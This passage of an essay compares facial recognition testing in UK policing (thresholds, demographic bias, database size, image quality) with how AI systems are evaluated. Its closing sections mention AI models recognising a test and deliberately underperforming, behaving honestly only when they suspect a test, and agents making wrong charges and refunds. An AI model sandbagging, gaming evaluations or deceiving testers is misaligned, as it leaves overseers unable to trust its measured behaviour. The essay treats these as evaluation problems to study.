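The contrast so far is too favorable to biometrics. A matcher performs the same task outside the laboratory, but its error rates change. The two British forces in *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, already knew from NIST's tests that their algorithm performed well. They still had the National Physical Laboratory test it to find out how it would perform in police use.

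One of those uses is live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Computer Weekly reports that at a threshold of 0.6 the system would wrongly match about one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces. At that rate, police who scanned 60,000 people could expect about ten false alerts.

Small changes to the threshold mattered a great deal. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* gives the laboratory's results for a much larger watchlist of about 178,000 images:

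| Threshold | False positives |
|---|---|
| 0.64 or higher | None |
| 0.60 to 0.62 | Eight, with no statistically significant difference between groups |
| 0.56 and 0.58 | More, with significantly more Black people affected |

The eight errors in the middle row are too few to show that the system treats the groups equally, but the last row shows that an operator could introduce a measurable bias by moving the threshold a few hundredths.

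Police can change a tool's threshold after it has been tested. The search tool on the Police National Database produced many false matches at a threshold of 0.8 and none at 0.9. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned in September 2024, from an earlier review by the laboratory, that the tool was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its decision the following month, after forces complained about lost leads. The council and the Home Office refused to say what threshold the police now use.

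About 420 of every 1,000 searches stopped producing a possible match under the stricter setting. These figures don't show how many of those leads were genuine. In the laboratory's later test, even a threshold of 0.9 lost only 2–13% of genuine matches, depending on the group. That might suggest most of the lost leads were false, but police pictures are often worse than those in a controlled test, and poor pictures lower the scores of genuine matches too. To find out, the police would have had to follow up a sample of the lost leads.

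Database size, the subject of an annex in ISO/IEC's Part 1, probably makes a further difference. The laboratory searched about 180,000 images, while the police database has more than 19 million, about 105 times as many. If every comparison were independent, the false match rate per search for white people at 0.8 would rise from 0.04% to about 4% on the full database, and the rate for Black women would rise from 9.9% to nearly 100%. The real increase is probably smaller, because false matches cluster on certain faces and officers may be able to narrow a search. Still, the laboratory's percentages can't be taken as the rates in police use.

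Image quality varies as well. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) describes a November inspectorate report, which found that officers had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. It also found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead that needed further checks before they acted on it. The BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* reports that searches in Scotland found a potential match only 2% of the time. One successful search there involved a custody photograph more than 20 years old, so ageing doesn't always prevent a match, but a single case is little evidence of how often it does.

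The police database was also still running version 5.5 of the software when the vendor had reached 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The laboratory tested 5.5 for that reason, so its results were relevant to the police even though they didn't describe the vendor's latest product.

Accurate test reports couldn't determine which threshold the police would choose or how carefully they would check a match. Those operator decisions need separate oversight. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

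Biometric results also need care when applied outside the laboratory, but testers know most of the causes of changes in error rates and can measure their effects. They can blur the pictures, use older ones, enlarge the database or rescore the results at another threshold, and see how much the error rates change. An AI tester can vary the conditions too, but the model may respond to what it infers about the purpose of the test, and the tester can't hold that inference constant.

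### Which AI evaluations come closest to face matching

Testing a safeguard classifier on stored requests is the AI evaluation most like a fixed recognition task. Like a biometric matcher, the classifier has a threshold and two error rates, and the tester can rescore the same requests at any threshold. The main difference is in the labels. Whether two photographs show the same person is a fact, but developers may have different policies on which biology questions are too dangerous to answer. Results on stored requests also become less useful as attackers adapt to the classifier.

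The virology test is a fixed question set with stored items and an answer key, so another tester can repeat it and check the arithmetic. It is simpler than a biometric test in some ways, because it has no threshold and only one kind of error. But its score is hard to interpret because it stands for a different ability in the real world, and the test becomes less useful as models approach the top score. A model could also recognise the test and deliberately underperform, so the measurement isn't quite as passive as comparing two photographs.

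Open-ended agent tasks are much less like a fixed recognition task. An agent can reach an acceptable result by many routes and go wrong in ways the tester didn't foresee, so there is no complete answer key. The Princeton researchers found, for example, that wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violation on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They learned this by reading the full records of what the agents did; the final scores would not have shown it. Results may also be less consistent from one run to the next. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports moderate gains in reliability over 24 months in highly structured environments and barely any on open-ended tasks, though accuracy rose steadily.

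Tests for deception differ most from a fixed recognition task. The tester usually can't observe whether a model meant to mislead, and has to infer it from the model's words, actions or internal activity. A model can also change its behaviour when it recognises a test, so a low rate of deception might come from an honest model or from one that behaves well when it suspects a test. By the Rule of 3, 3,000 independent runs without deception would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the deception rate under the conditions of the test. If the model recognised every run as a test, those runs would support no limit on the rate with ordinary users.
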